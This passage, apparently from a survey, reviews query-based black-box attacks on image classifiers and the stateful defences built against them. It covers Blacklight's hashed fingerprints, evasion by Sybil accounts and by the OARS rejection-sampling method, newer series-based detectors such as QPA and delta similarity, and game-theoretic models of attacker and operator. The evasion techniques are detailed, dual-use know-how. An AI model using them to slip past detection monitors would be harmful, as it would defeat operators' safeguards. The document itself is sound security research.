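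Disguising the queries with a second network worked better. The network was trained to redraw a picture so that two versions of it lay far apart but kept the same label. With it, NES succeeded on 76% of pictures and triggered 97 detections, or one per 138 queries. Blinding can also ruin the attack it is meant to protect. Random brightness changes made the labels misleading, so the Boundary Attack shortened its steps too early and its success rate fell from 100% to 2%.

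Chen, Carlini and Wagner also estimated how much time or money an attacker with a single account would need to stay undetected, assuming the attacker knew which queries would trigger the alarm. If the service kept queries for 100 hours, the attacker would have to wait for them to expire 97 times, which would take more than a year in total. If it kept the last 10,000 queries, the attacker could push out the old ones by sending unrelated pictures. At Google's prices at the time, this would cost about 1,500 dollars, compared with about 20 dollars for an attack on an undefended service.

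### Why extra accounts defeat per-account storage

An attacker with many accounts doesn't need to wait or use extra pictures. Each new account starts with an empty store, so its first 50 queries are safe. The attacker saves the best picture so far, opens another account and continues from there. Security researchers call false identities that one person controls Sybil accounts, and Li and colleagues cite measurements showing that these accounts are common in online attacks.

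The number of accounts needed is roughly the number of queries divided by 50, so this defence gets weaker as attacks become more efficient. In 2023, Feng and colleagues ran newer attacks against it on CIFAR-10. HopSkipJumpAttack needed 1,063 queries and 21 accounts. SurFree, a label-only attack that searches random directions without estimating a gradient, needed 146 queries and 3 accounts. Both succeeded every time, and the account totals include an extra one that the attacker used to find out whether the service bans accounts. An operator can ask for a credit card or a phone number at registration, but this may not deter an attacker who needs only three accounts, even if it would deter one who needs 288.

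### Blacklight's fingerprints

Blacklight, which Li and colleagues presented at a conference in 2022, compares each query with the stored queries of all customers, so an attacker gains nothing by opening more accounts. But it must then search far more stored queries. Comparing one ImageNet picture with a million others value by value took 23 minutes on the team's server. Blacklight avoids this slow comparison by reducing each picture to a short fingerprint that it can look up in a table.

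A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values between 0 and 255. Blacklight first quantises the picture by sorting these values into bins 50 steps wide. Values from 0 to 49 become 0, values from 50 to 99 become 1, and so on. A change from 112 to 118 disappears because both values fall into the same bin.

Blacklight then lays the rows end to end and moves a window 20 values wide along them, one value at a time. This gives $3{,}072-20+1=3{,}053$ overlapping segments. A hash function converts each segment into a long number that looks random. Identical segments always produce the same number, but changing even one value produces an unrelated number. Nobody can feasibly recover a segment from its number. The operator mixes in a secret random value, the salt, so that an attacker who knows the method still can't compute the hashes.

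Blacklight sorts the 3,053 hashes numerically and keeps the first 50. Because the hashes look random, these 50 are effectively a random sample of the segments, but the same picture always yields the same sample. A nearly identical picture has nearly the same hashes, so it yields nearly the same 50.

Finally, Blacklight looks up the 50 hashes in its global store. If any earlier picture shares more than 25 of them, the two pictures collide and the service rejects the query. Later papers express this setting as a threshold of 0.5. The lookup takes about the same time regardless of how many pictures the store holds. Each fingerprint takes up 1,600 bytes, so a million pictures need 1.6 gigabytes.

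An unaltered HopSkipJumpAttack has little chance of passing this test, as a rough calculation shows. For a CIFAR-10 picture at a distance of 20 from the original, two probes from the same batch have only about two of their 3,072 values in different bins. Each value belongs to at most 20 segments, so about 40 of the 3,053 segments differ. The two probes should therefore share about 49 of their 50 hashes.

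Li and colleagues chose to reject matching queries because the attacker learns nothing about the boundary from a rejection. Banning accounts would punish an honest customer heavily for one accidental match, and an attacker would switch to another account. They also considered misdirection but expected it to need more computation and record-keeping.

### What the original evaluation found

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight on handwritten digits (MNIST), traffic signs (GTSRB), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They ran five attacks, three of which use only labels, and allowed each up to 100,000 queries per picture. Blacklight detected every attack before it finished. The first detection usually came after 2 to 7 queries, but after 19 to 48 for the Boundary Attack. When the service rejected all flagged queries, no attack succeeded.

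The table shows the share of queries that Blacklight flagged in the three label-only attacks, with the 2019 detector for comparison.

| Attack | Digits | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | CIFAR-10, 2019 detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, label-only | 98.9% | 98.0% | 98.4% | 95.2% | 1.3% |
| Boundary Attack | 61.6% | 64.0% | 68.8% | 94.9% | 1.0% |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 98.3% | 98.3% | 96.4% | 98.3% | 1.7% |

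The 2019 detector flagged so few queries because it deletes an account's stored pictures after each detection and then has to collect 50 more before it can flag another query. Attackers who carried on after each detection succeeded against it 78% to 100% of the time. Chen, Carlini and Wagner would have counted the accounts those attackers used up, so the comparison mostly reflects Li and colleagues' assumption that accounts cost nothing.

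The zero success rate is weaker evidence for Blacklight in some combinations of attack and dataset than in others. Even without a defence, fewer than half of the label-only NES attacks finished within 100,000 queries on digits, traffic signs and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 is a better test, because half of the HopSkipJumpAttack runs there needed at most 957 queries.

Li and colleagues also tried query blinding against Blacklight on CIFAR-10. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.0005, about an eighth of a brightness step, cut HopSkipJumpAttack's success rate to 20%, and small rotations cut it to 5%. The Boundary Attack still succeeded 90% of the time with rotations, but Blacklight detected all the successful runs.

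In a harder test, the attacker knew every setting except the salt and changed just enough values in each query to avoid a collision with any earlier one. With HopSkipJumpAttack and a fast score-based attack, the accumulated changes exceeded the permitted distance after 533 queries. This margin of safety is rather thin, because a typical HopSkipJumpAttack run needs less than twice that many queries.

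To limit storage, the operator empties the store once a day and picks a new salt. An attacker can stop at each rejection and continue after the next reset. HopSkipJumpAttack needed 1,125 queries over 1,092 resets to attack one picture this way, or about three years, and label-only NES would take 180 years. Queries about unrelated pictures rarely collide, so an attacker could work on thousands of pictures during the same three years.

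All of these tests used disguises that people chose before the attack and did not adjust during it. But attackers can use a stateful defence's responses to tune their disguises. Chen, Carlini and Wagner had noticed that each ban reveals a little about the secret encoder, but they estimated the leak at about 5.6 bits per account, too little to be useful. Blacklight rejects a query when it finds a match, so attackers learn the result after every query. In 2023, Feng and colleagues used these rejections to break it.

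### The trade-off between detection and false positives

An operator who accepts weaker matches can catch better disguised queries, but will also reject more legitimate ones. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derived limits on this trade-off in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. Their theorems concern an attacker who adds independent Gaussian noise $\delta$ with standard deviation $\beta$ to every value of an image.

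They begin with a simplified defence that rounds each value to the nearest whole number and flags a query only if every rounded value matches an earlier query. Honest pictures cluster around separate points with whole-number coordinates, which is a favourable case for the operator. Write $\alpha_{\text{det}}$ for the share of attack queries that the defence flags and $\alpha_{\text{fp}}$ for the false-positive rate. Their proof gives

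$$\alpha_{\text{det}}\le 1-(1-\alpha_{\text{fp}})\;P\big(\max_i|\delta_i|>\tfrac12\big).$$

The last factor is the probability that the noise moves at least one value by more than half a bin. Their theorem replaces it with the probability that the noise moves every value that far, which gives a valid but much looser limit.

With 3,072 values and no false positives, the tighter bound falls steeply as $\beta$ grows. The defence can detect at most 99.8% of noisy queries when $\beta$ is 0.1 of a bin, 82% at 0.125 and 7% at 0.15. A defence that required an exact match would therefore miss most queries with even moderate noise, which is a reason for Blacklight to hash short segments and accept a match on half of them.

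Their second theorem covers any defence that converts a picture into features $H(x)$ and flags a query whose features lie within a distance $\tau$ of stored ones. It assumes that distances between features stay roughly in proportion to distances between pictures:

$$K_L\|x_1-x_2\|\le\|H(x_1)-H(x_2)\|\le K_U\|x_1-x_2\|.$$

Let $M$ be the average distance between two honest pictures. A large $\tau$ would flag many honest pairs, so a given false-positive rate limits $\tau$ to at most $K_U M/(1-\alpha_{\text{fp}})$. A flagged attack query, on the other hand, must have noise no longer than $\tau/K_L$. Together these give

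$$\alpha_{\text{det}}\le P\left(\|\delta\|_2\le\frac{K_U}{K_L}\cdot\frac{M}{1-\alpha_{\text{fp}}}\right).$$

The limit falls as the noise grows and rises with the false-positive rate, but it is too loose to guide an operator. Because $K_U/K_L$ is at least 1, the limit stays close to 100% until the noise is about as large as the distance between two unrelated photographs, and noise that strong would obscure the picture. The theorem also defines a false positive as a match between two given pictures, whereas a real service compares each query with everything in its store. Blacklight's hashes don't meet the proportionality assumption either, because changing one value can replace a hash entirely.

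The better evidence comes from experiments by Hooda and colleagues, who measured false positives for Blacklight and PIHA on samples of up to a million pictures. PIHA, a 2023 defence that also uses a global store and rejects matches, blurs a picture, keeps only its hues, sums them over blocks of 7 by 7 pixels and records how each block compares with its neighbours. For both defences, any setting that caught more attack queries also flagged more legitimate ones, and stronger noise made this trade-off worse. An attacker who adds more noise to avoid detection also gets less information from each query, because gradients estimated from widely scattered samples were less useful for fooling the classifier.

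Feng and colleagues raised Blacklight's threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, so that about 15 shared hashes out of 50 are enough to reject a query. On about a million small photographs from the collection that CIFAR-10 comes from, this raised the false-positive rate from 0.2% to 0.9%. Li and colleagues found a similar rate of 0.74% on CIFAR-10 when they lowered the required number of shared hashes to 15.

These rates matter more because attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives a million honest queries in a day and one attacker sends 1,000, of which Blacklight flags 964. At the default threshold, about two-thirds of the flagged queries come from honest customers, and at a threshold of 0.7 about nine-tenths do. Customers can tolerate an occasional rejection, but an operator who banned accounts for flagged queries would mostly ban honest people.

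Accepting more false positives doesn't always improve detection. When Li and colleagues let attackers change a picture by four times the usual amount, Blacklight at its default setting detected only 40% of Boundary Attack runs and 40% of HopSkipJumpAttack runs. Requiring only 15 shared hashes raised detection to 95% for the Boundary Attack but left it at 40% for HopSkipJumpAttack.

The rate of false matches also rises with the size of the store. If one pair of unrelated photographs in a billion matched by accident, a new query would have about a 0.1% chance of a false match in a store of a million pictures and about 1% in a store of ten million. This may partly explain why Li and colleagues reported a rate below 0.1% at the default setting, on test sets of 10,000 to 50,000 pictures, while Feng and colleagues found 0.2% on a much larger collection. Emptying the store every day keeps the rate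 down. Storing queries for longer would slow patient attackers but inconvenience more customers.

### Honest traffic that repeats itself

The false-positive rates above come from collections of mostly unrelated photographs, but some customers send very similar ones. For example, every frame from a fixed camera over a road shows the same tarmac, signs and buildings. If a passing car changes a fifth of the segments and the light stays steady, two frames still share about 40 of their 50 hashes, far more than Blacklight needs to reject a query.

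Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, tested this with 100 sequences of 50 camera stills each. Blacklight flagged all 100 with its settings for CIFAR-10 and 96 with its settings for ImageNet. It also flagged 18 of 100 sequences of randomly chosen ImageNet photographs. When the researchers tuned the settings for the best overall accuracy, Blacklight flagged no benign sequences, but it caught only 53 of 100 attack sequences on CIFAR-10 and 41 on ImageNet, where the default settings had caught all of them.

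So an operator with camera customers can't fix the problem by adjusting Blacklight's settings. The number-plate readers that Feng and colleagues list among the likely targets would produce this sort of traffic. Exempting such customers from the check would restore their service, but anyone who got hold of an exempt account could then attack without being checked.

Lee and colleagues suggest tracking how the classifier's confidence changes over a run of similar pictures. The operator can see these scores even if customers get only labels. During an attack, each query depends on earlier answers, so the scores tend to drift, while the scores for camera stills should vary without a pattern. In their experiment, a statistical test for this drift caught every attack and flagged none of the camera sequences. A scene that changes steadily, such as a street at dusk, could make the scores for camera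 stills drift too.

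## How OARS evades stateful defences, and the defences that answered it

By rejecting or answering a query, Blacklight reveals to the attacker whether that query was too close to a stored one. Feng and colleagues exploited this leak in Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling (OARS), which uses the defence as an oracle to find out how far apart queries have to be. With OARS, label-only attacks that had never beaten Blacklight on CIFAR-10 succeeded more than 80% of the time. Most newer defences respond by analysing whole series of queries instead of single pairs.

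### Learning how far apart queries must be

Query blinding disguises each query by an amount chosen in advance. If the amount is too small, the queries collide, and if it is too large, the labels are of little use. OARS finds a workable amount by experiment.

In the first part of the method, adaptation, the attacker picks a spread for the random queries, sends a few and counts the collisions. The attacker widens the spread if there are too many collisions and narrows it if there are few or none. This binary search ends near the smallest spread that rarely causes collisions. It relies on wider spreads causing fewer collisions, which is true of any defence that rejects a query for being close to another.

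Some queries still collide by chance. In the second part, resampling, the attacker drops the rejected query and draws another from the same distribution, which statisticians call rejection sampling. The attacker doesn't need to know which defence the service runs, and the defence stays on throughout.

OARS modifies existing attacks, and in HopSkipJumpAttack it changes all three stages. The attacker lengthens the probes until they stop colliding, and lengthens the step in the same way. The last queries of the binary search for the boundary are almost identical, so OARS ends that search early, at a distance that the defence still tolerates.

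HopSkipJumpAttack can cope with these changes. In the flat-boundary calculation given earlier, the accuracy of the estimate depends on the numbers of probes and dimensions but not on the length of the probes, so longer probes make it less accurate only where the boundary curves. Longer probes also make up for the shortened binary search, since they can still cross the boundary from a picture that isn't quite on it.

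### Results against Blacklight and other defences

Feng and colleagues applied OARS to six attacks. Four use only labels: HopSkipJumpAttack, the Boundary Attack, SurFree and QEBA, a version of HopSkipJumpAttack that draws its probes from a smaller set of directions. The other two, NES and Square, use scores. They tested the attacks against four defences: Blacklight, PIHA, the 2019 detector that bans accounts, and a detector for industrial malware. The data came from CIFAR-10, ImageNet, and sets of celebrity faces and malware programs. Each attack ran on 100 samples with up to 100,000 queries per sample.

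Every unmodified attack had a 0% success rate against Blacklight, but this baseline is weak because the team stopped those attacks at the first collision. A fairer comparison is with attackers who resample after a collision but don't adapt the spread. The table shows success rates against Blacklight, with average queries per successful attack in brackets.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, resampling only | CIFAR-10, full OARS | ImageNet, resampling only | ImageNet, full OARS |
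|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack, targeted | 0% | 82% (1,615) | 0% | 50% (27,620) |
| QEBA, targeted | 0% | 98% (1,294) | 0% | 50% (37,924) |
| Boundary Attack, untargeted | 7% | 98% (3,302) | 28% | 38% (4,262) |
| SurFree, untargeted | 79% | 81% (145) | 71% | 93% (1,006) |
| NES, targeted, uses scores | 0% | 99% (1,540) | 0% | 100% (10,551) |
| Square, untargeted, uses scores | 0% | 93% (218) | 0% | 84% (173) |

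Attacks that estimate a gradient get nearly all their success from adaptation, because their probes sit so close together that a replacement collides just as the first one did. SurFree searches random directions and needs few queries, so on CIFAR-10 it beat Blacklight by resampling alone. Adding query blinding to resampling did not help, and no label-only attack then exceeded 6% success on CIFAR-10.

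Each test used 100 samples, so a gap of a few points may be due to chance. A repeat on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images gave 86% for HopSkipJumpAttack and 99% for the Boundary Attack, close to the first results.

Blacklight still gave some protection on ImageNet. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured attack success rates on similar classifiers without any defence. HopSkipJumpAttack and the Boundary Attack both reached 100% on ImageNet, so their drops to 50% and 38% respectively against Blacklight show real protection. QEBA reached only 53% without a defence, so its 50% against Blacklight is hardly a drop. An operator also has to withstand the best attack available, and SurFree succeeded on 93% of ImageNet pictures.

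Feng and colleagues report that at least one attack succeeded 99% of the time or more against every combination of defence and dataset. Against Blacklight, only NES, which needs scores, reached that rate. The best label-only attack against Blacklight reached 98% on CIFAR-10, 93% on ImageNet and 98% on faces. PIHA did no better overall. SurFree beat it on every ImageNet picture and every face, with or without adaptation. Against the malware detector, HopSkipJumpAttack and QEBA both reached 100%.

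A preliminary test on film reviews suggests that the method also works on text. Blacklight cut the success rate of TextFooler, an attack that swaps words for synonyms, from 100% to 0%. Tuning the number of edits between queries raised the rate to 78%, although the successful texts had a fifth of their words changed.

The defence makes attacks more expensive, but not by enough to stop anyone with a reason to attack. Services charged about $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries, and Feng and colleagues put the extra cost of each adversarial example at roughly $1 to $18. HopSkipJumpAttack on ImageNet, where queries roughly doubled, was at the top of that range. On CIFAR-10, the attack needed 1,615 queries against Blacklight, compared with 1,246 in the undefended test by Li, Zhang and colleagues. The attacker also has to choose a search range for the spread, which is done once per dataset and took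 about 1,000 queries.

### Why new settings did not help

Making Blacklight stricter did not stop the attacks. Feng and colleagues found that every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time at their higher threshold of 0.7. The distances between attack queries grew with the threshold, as the adaptation step found the new limit without the researchers' help.

Changing the fingerprint did even less to stop the attacks. The team tried other segment lengths and bin widths, with the threshold set to keep false positives at 0.2%, and all six attacks still succeeded at least 80% of the time. They then replaced Blacklight's fingerprint with two widely used methods for recognising copies of a picture, PHash and Facebook's PDQ. NES with OARS succeeded 99% of the time against PHash and 96% against PDQ.

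Running Blacklight and PIHA together on CIFAR-10 lowered the success rate of HopSkipJumpAttack to 67% and of the Boundary Attack to 89%. The attacker can treat the pair as one defence with a stricter rule and use the same search to find a spread that satisfies both. The pair also rejects more legitimate queries than either defence alone. An operator could instead hide the collisions by returning random labels, but Feng and colleagues object that a wrong label may be what the attacker wants.

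Others have found ways past Blacklight that need less probing. Lee and colleagues exploit the fact that two images can look alike but share no hashes if every segment contains one value that has crossed into another bin. They added a random pattern of such changes to the Boundary Attack and evaded Blacklight at its recommended settings, though they give an example of the result and no success rate. Liu and colleagues made a randomised version of their own 2026 attack to evade Blacklight, the stateful defence they chose to test three years after OARS.

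### Judging the series instead of the pair

OARS works because stateful defences judge each query by a single distance. An attacker who keeps every query just beyond the detection threshold can continue indefinitely, even though a person looking at the whole series would see hundreds of variations on one photograph. Li, Zhang and colleagues designed Query Provenance Analysis (QPA) to use the whole series.

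QPA stores queries as a graph. Each new query becomes a node, which QPA links to the most similar earlier query. The link's weight is the share of hashes the two queries have in common, and QPA omits links below a cut-off set from the similarity among about 1,000 initial benign images. Benign queries mostly remain isolated nodes, while attack queries form a branching tree because the attack sends a batch of probes around one image before moving to the next.

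The score of a connected group is the sum of its link weights,

$$\mathrm{PAS}(G)=\sum_{e\in G} w_e .$$

Suppose a pairwise defence rejects any query that shares more than half its hashes with an earlier one, and an attacker keeps the share at 40%. The defence accepts every query. After 30 queries, however, the group has 29 links of 0.4, which add up to a score of 11.6, and each further query raises the score. QPA uses the sum because an average would stay at 0.4.

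A statistical test for outliers picks out groups with unusually high scores. A small neural network then checks whether each suspicious group resembles an attack, and QPA rejects the queries in groups that do. This second check helps avoid rejecting legitimate customers' queries. Without it, the false-positive rate in tests with HopSkipJumpAttack rose from zero to an average of 5.3%.

The table compares success rates with OARS on CIFAR-10, and the last row gives the average over all six attacks and all datasets tested.

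| Attack with OARS | Blacklight | PIHA | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 82% | 76% | 5% |
| Boundary Attack | 98% | 90% | 0% |
| SurFree | 81% | 67% | 6% |
| QEBA | 98% | 95% | 18% |
| Square | 93% | 99% | 20% |
| All attacks and datasets | 77.63% | 87.72% | 4.08% |

On ImageNet, no attack succeeded against QPA. Square and QEBA did best on CIFAR-10 because they sometimes finish within ten queries, and QPA doesn't evaluate a group of queries until it has more than 15. The figures for Blacklight and PIHA match those of Feng and colleagues to the percentage point on all three datasets the two papers share, so they probably don't independently confirm that OARS works.

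QPA also causes fewer false alarms on repetitive traffic. It wrongly flagged 0.23% of frames from 100 videos of faces, compared with 31.68% for Blacklight and 23.66% for PIHA. In streams where 1% of the queries came from unmodified attacks, its average false-positive rate was 0.04%.

In these tests OARS received QPA's rejections and tuned itself on them, so the attacker was self-adaptive. But OARS looks for a safe distance between two queries, and QPA has no such distance once a group of queries looks suspicious. In one run of NES on ImageNet, every query passed as harmless when judged by itself, yet the attack stopped after 614 queries because it could find no direction that QPA would accept. The evaluation did not test an attack redesigned to break up the graph, for instance by tuning queries to stay below the cut-off for links. Li, Zhang and colleagues argue that the large steps this requires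 would ruin the attack and couldn't remove all similarity. That is plausible, but Blacklight's designers also had good arguments for their defence, and OARS still evaded it.

Their estimate that a patient attacker would need 333 days assumes an average of 6,721 queries per attack, but some attacks need far fewer. QPA empties its store every 24 hours, so an attacker could send about 20 queries, stop at the rejection and resume the next day. SurFree needed only 167 queries on an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, and QPA took about 45 queries to detect it, so the same calculation gives less than four days.

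### The angle between successive changes

A different trace survives however far apart the probes are. Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, look at how each query differs from the one before. For queries $x_{i-2}$, $x_{i-1}$ and $x_i$, they compute the cosine of the angle between two successive changes and call it delta similarity:

$$\delta_i=x_i-x_{i-1},\qquad \mathrm{DS}_i=\frac{\delta_{i-1}\cdot\delta_i}{\|\delta_{i-1}\|_2\,\|\delta_i\|_2}.$$

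Take three successive probes from HopSkipJumpAttack, $x+ru_1$, $x+ru_2$ and $x+ru_3$, where $r$ is their length and the $u$'s are random directions of length 1. In thousands of dimensions, random directions are almost exactly at right angles, so products such as $u_1\cdot u_2$ are close to zero. The two changes are $r(u_2-u_1)$ and $r(u_3-u_2)$. Each has length $\sqrt2\,r$, and their product is about $-r^2$, which gives

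$$\mathrm{DS}\approx\frac{-r^2}{\sqrt2\,r\cdot\sqrt2\,r}=-\tfrac12 ,$$

an angle of 120 degrees. NES sends its probes in opposite pairs and produces $-0.707$, or 135 degrees. The length $r$ cancels out, so an attacker who lengthens all the probes equally, as OARS does, leaves the angle as it was.

Honest queries have nearly the same average, since similar algebra applies to any three unrelated points. The supplement to *Mind the Gap* reports a mean of $-0.494$ for unrelated CIFAR-10 photographs. But the photographs' values are much more spread out, with a standard deviation of about 0.39, while a calculation for random probes in 3,072 dimensions gives about 0.01. In a histogram, an attack therefore appears as a sharp spike and honest traffic as a broad hump. HopSkipJumpAttack adds further spikes at 1 and $-1$ because its binary search moves back and forth along a line.

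The detector collects the last 256 values in a histogram and passes it to a small neural network. Park and colleagues tested it on 100,000 queries from each of six attacks. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it detected at least 99.99% of HopSkipJumpAttack queries and 99.56% of Boundary Attack queries. The long histogram mainly helps to identify which attack is being used. In a separate test, the detector still caught all the HopSkipJumpAttack traffic with only 16 queries, which matters against attacks that finish in a couple of hundred queries.

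The method depends on the order of queries. One harmless picture between two probes spoils the angle measurement, and on a busy service other customers would supply such pictures even if the attacker didn't. Park and colleagues therefore put a filter in front of the detector. It reduces each picture to a 32-by-32 map of its outlines and passes on only queries that resemble recent ones. When attackers mixed in harmless pictures, the detection rate stayed between 98.9% and 99.9%. In results the team calls preliminary, an extended filter that sorts queries into separate streams caught more than 99% of attacks that alternated between two pictures. But the filter compares pictures for similarity, so it relies on the kind of test that OARS was made to evade.

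The attackers in these experiments knew how the detector worked. Some varied the length of the noise from probe to probe, which changes the angles, but the detector caught at least 99.2% of their queries. Others gave the noise a shifting average instead of centring it on zero. Detection stayed at 100% until the shift reached about a quarter of the picture's range of pixel values. At a somewhat larger shift, NES succeeded on 10.2% of pictures and HopSkipJumpAttack on 61.5%. An attacker might accept a lower success rate in exchange for a real chance of going unnoticed. These attacks were adapted to the detector but not self-adaptive, because they varied the noise within limits fixed beforehand.

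### Confidence histories and an inconclusive test

The June 2026 defence by Lee and colleagues also judges series of queries, looking for drift in the classifier's confidence. It first groups similar queries. Once a group has at least 15, it takes the classifier's confidence in the label of the group's first picture for each query and applies the Ljung–Box test, a standard check for whether values in a series depend on earlier ones.

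The first phase can flag queries more readily because the second phase clears innocent groups. It uses bins 80 steps wide where Blacklight uses 50, so a query has to change more before it looks new. It also rounds some values up at random. This interferes with the measurement OARS depends on, because two similar queries sometimes pass as different by chance and the attacker settles on a spread that is too small.

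Lee and colleagues mixed attack queries into thousands of photographs and camera stills. On CIFAR-10, their defence flagged every query from five attacks and no honest queries. On ImageNet, it flagged 98% to 100% of the attack queries and 3% to 9% of the honest ones. Blacklight at its default settings flagged 37% to 49% of the honest queries in the same ImageNet streams. The new defence's false-positive rate on ImageNet would still be high for a commercial service, although the streams contained far more near-identical camera stills than most services would receive.

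Their test against OARS covered only the first phase. They ran HopSkipJumpAttack and the Boundary Attack on 20 pictures from each dataset, with 50,000 queries per picture, and no attack succeeded. OARS had to use roughly twice as much noise as it did against Blacklight, which supports the explanation that the wider bins force queries too far apart to be useful.

The 0% result is still weak evidence, because the researchers also got 0% when they ran the same two attacks against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues had reported 82% and 98%. Either the researchers' version of OARS was much less effective or their conditions were much harder. Even without a defence, HopSkipJumpAttack needed 20,000 to 24,000 queries in their set-up, so a budget of 50,000 left little room for adaptation. The ImageNet comparison is more informative, because OARS beat Blacklight on 35% of pictures with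 HopSkipJumpAttack and 55% with the Boundary Attack, but never beat the new first phase. With only 20 pictures, however, zero successes is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%.

No attacker in the evaluation tried to disguise the drift in confidence that the second phase checks for. Lee and colleagues argue that the first phase would force an attacker who tried this to add too much noise. If so, the defence against adaptive attackers depends on the first phase, and the second mainly protects honest customers from the first phase's errors.

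## Leader-follower and simultaneous games between attacker and classifier

A stateful defence stops rejecting queries at a certain distance, and OARS can search for that distance because it stays fixed throughout. An operator could respond by changing the distance from time to time. The operator can use a game model to work out how often to use each setting, though the answer depends on the order of moves and what each side knows. *SoK* (2024), a framework for comparing what attackers know, treats the order of play and whether the game repeats as key to understanding adversarial examples in practice.

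### A game with two detection radii

Suppose the operator of the cat-and-dog service can choose a narrow or a wide detection radius, and the service rejects any query within that radius of a stored one. The attacker can send queries close together, which maps the boundary well, or spread them out, which maps it less well but avoids more rejections. The game is zero-sum, and the table gives the attacker's payoffs, which are invented for illustration.

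| Attacker's queries | Narrow radius | Wide radius |
|---|---|---|
| Close | 8 | 1 |
| Spread | 4 | 6 |

Both payoffs for the wide radius include 2 points of harm to honest users, because it sometimes rejects their queries. A real attacker may not care about this harm, but it is the same for both kinds of query, so it doesn't affect the attacker's choice between them. The equilibrium therefore stays the same if only the operator counts the harm.

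The attacker gains 8 with close queries if the operator always uses the narrow radius, and 6 with spread queries if the operator always uses the wide one, so the attacker gains at least 6 against any fixed radius. If the attacker has to commit first, spread queries are the best choice and gain 4, because the operator then picks the narrow radius. With fixed choices, each side therefore does 2 points better by moving second.

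The operator can do better by choosing at random. Let $q$ be the probability of the narrow radius. The attacker's expected gains are

$$\text{close: } 8q+(1-q)=1+7q,\qquad \text{spread: } 4q+6(1-q)=6-2q .$$

The attacker will pick whichever is larger. One rises with $q$ and the other falls, so the operator concedes least where they are equal, at $q=5/9$. Both attacks then gain $44/9$, or about 4.9. The same reasoning gives the attacker's probability $p$ of sending close queries:

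$$8p+4(1-p)=p+6(1-p),\qquad p=\tfrac{2}{9}.$$

This also gives $44/9$, the value of the game. Randomising lowers the operator's loss by about 1.1 points compared with a fixed wide radius and about 3.1 compared with a fixed narrow one.

The operator can safely publish the probability of 5/9, because both attacks gain the same amount on average against that mix. Only the radius currently in use has to stay secret, but a label-only attacker can discover it by sending two queries whose distance lies between the two radii, since they collide only under the wide one. If the operator draws a radius once and keeps it, an attacker who tests for it first gains 8 with probability 5/9 and 6 with probability 4/9. The average gain is 7.1, which is worse for the operator than always using the wide radius. Randomising therefore helps only if the operator draws again before the attacker can use what it has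 learned.

If neither side randomises, each keeps switching strategy in response to the other. Hamm and Mehra (2017), in *Machine vs Machine*, produced a similar cycle with classifiers for handwritten digits. A white-box attack raised an ordinary classifier's error rate from 2.6% to between 45% and 98%, depending on how much it altered the digits. Retraining on the altered digits brought the error rate down to between 1.0% and 1.7%. They then attacked the retrained classifier, retrained it again, and continued for 80 rounds. Each new classifier resisted the attack it had just trained on but not necessarily the next one. By round 80, the classifier was moderately robust to the other attacks as well.

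A classifier trained to minimise its loss against the attacker's best reply was more robust overall. This training in effect treated the operator as the player who moves first. The classifier was still vulnerable to changes generated by a neural network, because it was trained only against gradient-based attacks, and the solution to a game protects the operator only against the moves that the game includes.

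### Spam filters that commit first

In a leader-follower, or Stackelberg, game, one side commits to a move and the other responds. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) applies this model to email. The leader is an email provider that chooses a spam filter, and the follower is a single player representing all senders, honest and abusive. The senders see the whole filter and then rewrite their messages, with a penalty that grows with the square of the change.

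The filter gives message $x$ the score $w\cdot\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ lists the message's features, such as the words it contains, and $w$ their weights. A positive score means spam. The provider solves

$$\min_{w}\ \max_{D'\in R(w)} L(w,D').$$

Here $R(w)$ is the set of rewritten message collections that are best for the senders against filter $w$, and $L$ is the provider's loss. If several rewrites are equally good for the senders, the provider plans for the most harmful one.

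Such nested problems are hard to solve in general. Brückner and Scheffer found a manageable case, in which the senders' loss is smooth and convex and they can change the features freely. Each message then moves along the direction of $w$. In the simplest version, the senders' loss is proportional to the score, and their best reply lowers every score by $\|w\|^2/\rho$, where $\rho$ sets how heavily changes to a message are penalised. The provider can build this shift into training, which amounts to requiring a wider margin for spam than for legitimate mail.

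The game is not zero-sum, because the provider and the honest senders both want honest mail to arrive. Brückner and Scheffer compared filters on four email collections, training each filter on 400 early messages and testing it on later mail. In 80 comparisons, their best leader-follower filter was significantly better than a standard support vector machine 69 times and worse 6 times. It did better than a version that assumed a zero-sum game 48 times and worse 9 times.

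The leader-follower filter beat the simultaneous-move filter by only 16 to 14, so the order of moves hardly mattered in this test. But the test could not have shown much difference, because it used archived messages whose senders had never seen any of these filters. It measured how well the filters coped with changes in mail over the years.

Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, analysed the simultaneous version further. The provider can safely play the game's equilibrium if it is the only one, the senders play it too, and the senders know nothing about the filter in advance. Brückner and Scheffer noted in the 2011 paper that senders who can probe the filter violate the last condition.

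### Simultaneous moves without queries

In the game with two radii, the operator randomises because neither radius is best against both attacks. Pal and Vidal (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, study a game in which randomising gains nothing. An attacker and a defender simultaneously add changes, each of L2 length at most $\varepsilon$, to a picture before a two-label classifier receives it. The attacker can choose a different change for each picture, but the defender must either add the same change $v$ to every picture or draw a change at random. Both know the classifier's gradients and the other's strategy, including any probabilities. The attacker wins a point if the label changes and loses one otherwise.

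Pal and Vidal assume that the boundary is flat near each picture. The attacker then does best to move straight towards it, regardless of the defender's choice, because the two changes simply add up. This is the fast gradient method,

$$a(x)=-\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sgn}(f(x))\,\frac{\nabla f(x)}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2},$$

where $f$ is positive for one label and negative for the other. The defender's best reply is the $v$ that keeps the largest share of pictures at least $\varepsilon$ away from the boundary on the correct side. Pal and Vidal prove that these two strategies form an equilibrium.

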